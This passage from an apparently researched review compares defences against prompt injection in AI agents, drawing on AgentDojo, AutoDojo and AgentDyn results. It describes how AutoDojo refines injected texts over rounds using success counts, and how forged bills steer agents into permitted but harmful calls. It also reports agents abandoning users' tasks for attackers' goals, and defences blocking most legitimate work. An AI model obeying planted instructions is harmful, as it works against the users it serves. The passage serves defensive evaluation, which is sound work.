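The mean also hides changes in opposite directions. Given AgentDojo's nine banking goals and five Slack goals, the percentages correspond to a rise from 4 to 8 successful attacks in 216 banking attempts, and a fall from 13 to 5 in 120 Slack attempts. The banking rise of 1.8 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure (0.7 and 1.3), although Narisetty and colleagues dismiss it as within one standard deviation. Still, with so few successes, the rise is weak evidence that the adaptive attack works better in banking.

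No attack succeeded in the office workspace even without a defence, so it provides no evidence about security. The model could achieve only three of the six attack goals there when asked directly. Including this setting lowers all the mean attack rates by a third but doesn't change the ratio between them. Progent still halved the completion rate there, although there were no successful attacks to prevent.

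The three runs gave similar results, but they all used the same 24 user tasks at temperature zero. This shows that the test is repeatable, but not that other tasks would give similar results. A stronger model could do better or worse, since it might write better policies but also carry out more of the attacker's goals.

The approval setting matters more than the choice of model, because Progent's guarantee holds only between approved expansions. Narisetty and colleagues used the default configuration of Progent's public code, which they describe as "policy updates permitted, not narrow-only", but they don't give a version number. This configuration allowed the policy to expand during a task without human review. The test therefore measured how well a small model resisted attempts to make it expand the policy, and provides little evidence about the guarantee. If Progent had refused every expansion,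 an attack designed to cause one could have succeeded only through calls that the initial policy already allowed.

Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent's own developers also used automatic approval in their adaptive tests, in which about 0.5% to 4.2% of attacks succeeded.

Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building agent security tools on the same principle of checks outside the model. Their result favours that approach, and the study is not peer-reviewed, but they point out most of its weaknesses themselves. They call the result one small data point, which seems right.

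### Attacks that learn from their results

AutoDojo is a larger test, and it doesn't depend on one handwritten attack. For each attack goal, it works as follows:

1. It starts with texts from existing attacks and counts how many user tasks each one hijacks.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, studies the counts and guesses what kind of defence is active.
3. The model writes a new text, and AutoDojo tries it on the defended agent.
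4. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the new text that hijacked the most tasks.

The attacker sees only the number of successes. Each text has to work across all the requests that lead an agent to read it, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user will ask.

Ma and colleagues ran 389 combinations of user task and attack goal from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. As well as PIGuard, Progent and CaMeL, they tested DRIFT, in which one model plans the steps in advance and a model checks each later action against the plan. The table gives simple averages over the five models:

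| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | AutoDojo attack succeeds | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 22.8% | 73.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 9.8% | 43.5% |
| Progent | 2.9% | 3.6% | 67.4% |
| DRIFT | 1.7% | 4.1% | 54.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.6% | 0.6% | 37.2% |

PIGuard does better than Progent against the fixed attack, but worse once the attacker can adapt. The attack success rate against DRIFT more than doubles, probably because a model judges the agent's actions while the agent works. The rate against CaMeL doesn't change. These results support the idea that an attacker gains less from adapting to a fixed check than to a learned one.

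The figures are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. AutoDojo must return a newly written text even if an old one works better, so its average against undefended agents is lower than the fixed attack's. A real attacker would use whichever text worked better. For Progent and DRIFT, AutoDojo also developed its attacks against a cheaper supporting model than the one in the final test.

The attacker also knows less than in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues. It knows the general types of defence but not which one it faces. An attacker who had read CaMeL's code might find an attack that this search missed. Ma and colleagues ran each test only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

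The averages also hide large differences between models. With GPT-4o-mini, Progent cut the success rate of AutoDojo's attacks from 52.4% to 7.7%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the rate from only 1.8% to 0.5%, while task completion without an attack fell from 70.2% to 63.2%. For a model that already resists these attacks, the measured benefit is small, but task completion falls by about as much as it does for a less resistant model.

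### When the harmful call is a permitted one

When a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only on the bill, a forged bill can lead the agent to make exactly the kind of call the user requested.

Ma and colleagues grouped user tasks by how much they leave to outside text. Some requests give every detail, such as a new postal address. Others name the action but leave out details, as with the bill. The most open ones leave even the choice of action to outside text, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks succeeded at these rates:

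| What the user specified | No defence | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action and every detail | 32.3% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| The action but not every detail | 60.5% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| Neither | 79.2% | 8.3% | 4.2% |

Of the 30 attacks that beat Progent, 24 targeted tasks in the middle row. That row contains 61% of all cases, so an even spread would put about 18 there. This fits the bill example, but Ma and colleagues don't report how many of the 24 used only calls the policy allowed. Their results are therefore suggestive evidence about attacks through permitted actions, which Narisetty and colleagues left for their next study.

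Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, place such attacks outside its scope and state that it can't stop an attack that stays within the least privilege the task needs. Before calculating their 1.0% attack success rate, they removed two of AgentDojo's travel attacks, which only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They argue, reasonably, that an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily, but users would still end up in the wrong hotel.

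Checking where a value came from seems to help in banking. ROPE, another design in the AutoDojo tests, blocks a sensitive argument if its value comes from untrusted content rather than the user. With GPT-4o-mini, no banking attacks succeeded against ROPE or CaMeL, while 10.4% succeeded against each of Progent and DRIFT. These checks had little effect on how many of the 16 banking tasks the agent completed, which was nine without a defence, eight with ROPE and seven with CaMeL. However, four of the six people who wrote AutoDojo also developed ROPE, and an independent team would have more reason to look for its weaknesses.

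Ma and colleagues say that attacks on the most open tasks succeed at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. This holds for the three models in their main results, but in their full results, five of 24 such attacks (20.8%) succeeded against Progent with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The 24 attacks come from only four user tasks, so AgentDojo can't show much about how well any defence handles a to-do list.

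### Tasks that change along the way

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases, set in online shopping, GitHub and daily life. On average, a task takes about seven steps, twice as many as in AgentDojo. In every task, the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads, and at least one outside instruction is helpful. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and an agent whose defence ignores all outside instructions can't complete the purchase.

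According to Li and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this kind of replanning. The FIDES team's classification implies that the right steps depend on the data for about 20 tasks, so the count depends on the definition. By either count, most of the tasks suit a defence that fixes its plan at the start.

These are the completion rates on the new benchmark with no attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
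|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each defence blocks legitimate work in its own way. Tool Filter removes tools at the start that the agent needs later, such as the email tool for fetching a login code. Progent has trouble assigning the right permissions when there are many tools, and its mistakes accumulate until it blocks almost everything useful. DRIFT also relies on its first plan but can approve some departures from it.

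Even a low error rate can make an agent fail many long tasks. If each call a task needs had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly blocked, and the agent couldn't work around a refusal, it would finish 73% of three-call tasks (0.9³) but only 48% of seven-call tasks (0.9⁷).

CaMeL completed no tasks in any setting, with any model. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed plan, but it may also have lacked suitable security policies. Ma and colleagues decided not to run CaMeL on this benchmark because it would need extensive new policies for each group of tasks.

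Attack success was low for all these defences, but that means little when the agent can hardly do anything. A strict defence can also let attacks through. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on the same benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 6.7% of the user's tasks with no attack, while the fixed attack achieved 15.2% of the attacker's goals. The attacker's goals are deliberately simple, so one wrongly permitted call may be enough for an attack, whereas the user's task needs about seven correct permissions. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3% of tasks in that test, and 2.1% of fixed attacks succeeded.

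Li and colleagues conclude that training models to resist planted instructions may be more practical. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, completed 55.0% of the tasks, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. But the test again used AgentDojo's fixed attack, and the same kind of training had failed against the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues. AgentDojo results are therefore poor evidence of security, although they are good evidence of how many tasks an agent fails to complete because of a defence.

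The benchmark probably also overstates how much work most users would lose, because every task requires replanning. The team told the agents to finish without asking for confirmation, since they otherwise stopped and waited. This puts designs that depend on a person to approve new permissions at a disadvantage. Of the four defences in the table, DRIFT let agents complete the most tasks. Three of the benchmark's authors helped develop DRIFT, although its lead over Progent appears with all four models.

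### Calls, text and time

Completion rates don't include the cost of running a defence, so the next table combines the available figures for both. All completion rates were measured under attack, and a dash means no figure is available. Only rows with the same letter share a model and tests, so comparisons between rows with different letters aren't meaningful.

| Model and tests | Design | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Overhead |
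|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's attacks | None | 52.4% | 41.4% | – |
| A | Progent | 7.7% | 45.8% | – |
| A | DRIFT | 6.4% | 42.4% | – |
| A | ROPE | 4.4% | 49.6% | – |
| A | CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.9% | – |
| B: GPT-4o, AgentDyn, fixed attack | None | 37.8% | 55.5% | – |
| B | Progent | 1.7% | 5.8% | – |
| B | DRIFT | 0.8% | 27.1% | – |
| B | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| C: Qwen2.5-7B, 24 AgentDojo user tasks, fixed attack | None | 25.8% | 45.2% | – |
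| C | Progent | 4.2% | 27.1% | about 15 times the model calls |
| D: o3, AgentDojo | None | – | 84% | – |
| D | CaMeL | none within its threat model | 77% | 2.8 times the input text, 2.7 times the output |
| E: qwen3.5-flash, five code repairs | None | 63% | 96% | – |
| E | CapScope | 4% | 91% | 2.2 times the time |

In group A, an agent with Progent or ROPE completes more tasks under attack than an undefended one, because the undefended agent often abandons the user's task for the attacker's. Few real tasks are under attack, so the completion rate without an attack is a better guide to how much a defence hinders everyday use. Progent lowered that rate by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points across AutoDojo's five models, and CaMeL lowered it by 25 to 51.

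CaMeL lost only 7 points in group D, much less than in AutoDojo. Part of the reason may be that AutoDojo leaves out the office workspace, where nearly all tasks have steps that an agent can plan in advance. The models also differ, and o3 may write better programs than the smaller ones. But a capable model doesn't guarantee a small loss, since DeepSeek-v4-Flash completed 89.5% of the tasks without CaMeL and 38.6% with it.

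The factor of 15 for Progent is also surprising. An agent that makes *n* tool calls normally needs *n* + 1 model calls, counting the final reply. In the procedure that Shi and colleagues describe, Progent adds one call to write the first policy and at most two after each tool call, one to decide whether to update the policy and one to write the update. The total is then at most

(*n* + 1) + 1 + 2*n* = 3*n* + 2,

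which is less than three times as many. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the increase to writing and updating policies, but if the code they tested follows this procedure, most of it must come from something else. The agent may have kept trying after refusals, since Progent's default message tells it to try other tools. A better model might waste fewer calls. Model calls also differ in length, so 15 times as many doesn't mean 15 times the price.

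Replaying recorded actions is much cheaper than running live agents, but it can't show whether an agent would try again after a refusal, take a longer route or give up. In one replay test, Zheng and colleagues found that IntentCap covered all 3,813 legitimate actions.

None of these figures includes the work of writing policies. CaMeL's results in group A rely on policies that its developers wrote for AgentDojo's settings, and a company would have to write its own for every set of tools it connects. Progent avoids most of that work by having a model write the policies, but this adds model calls, and an attacker could try to manipulate the model.
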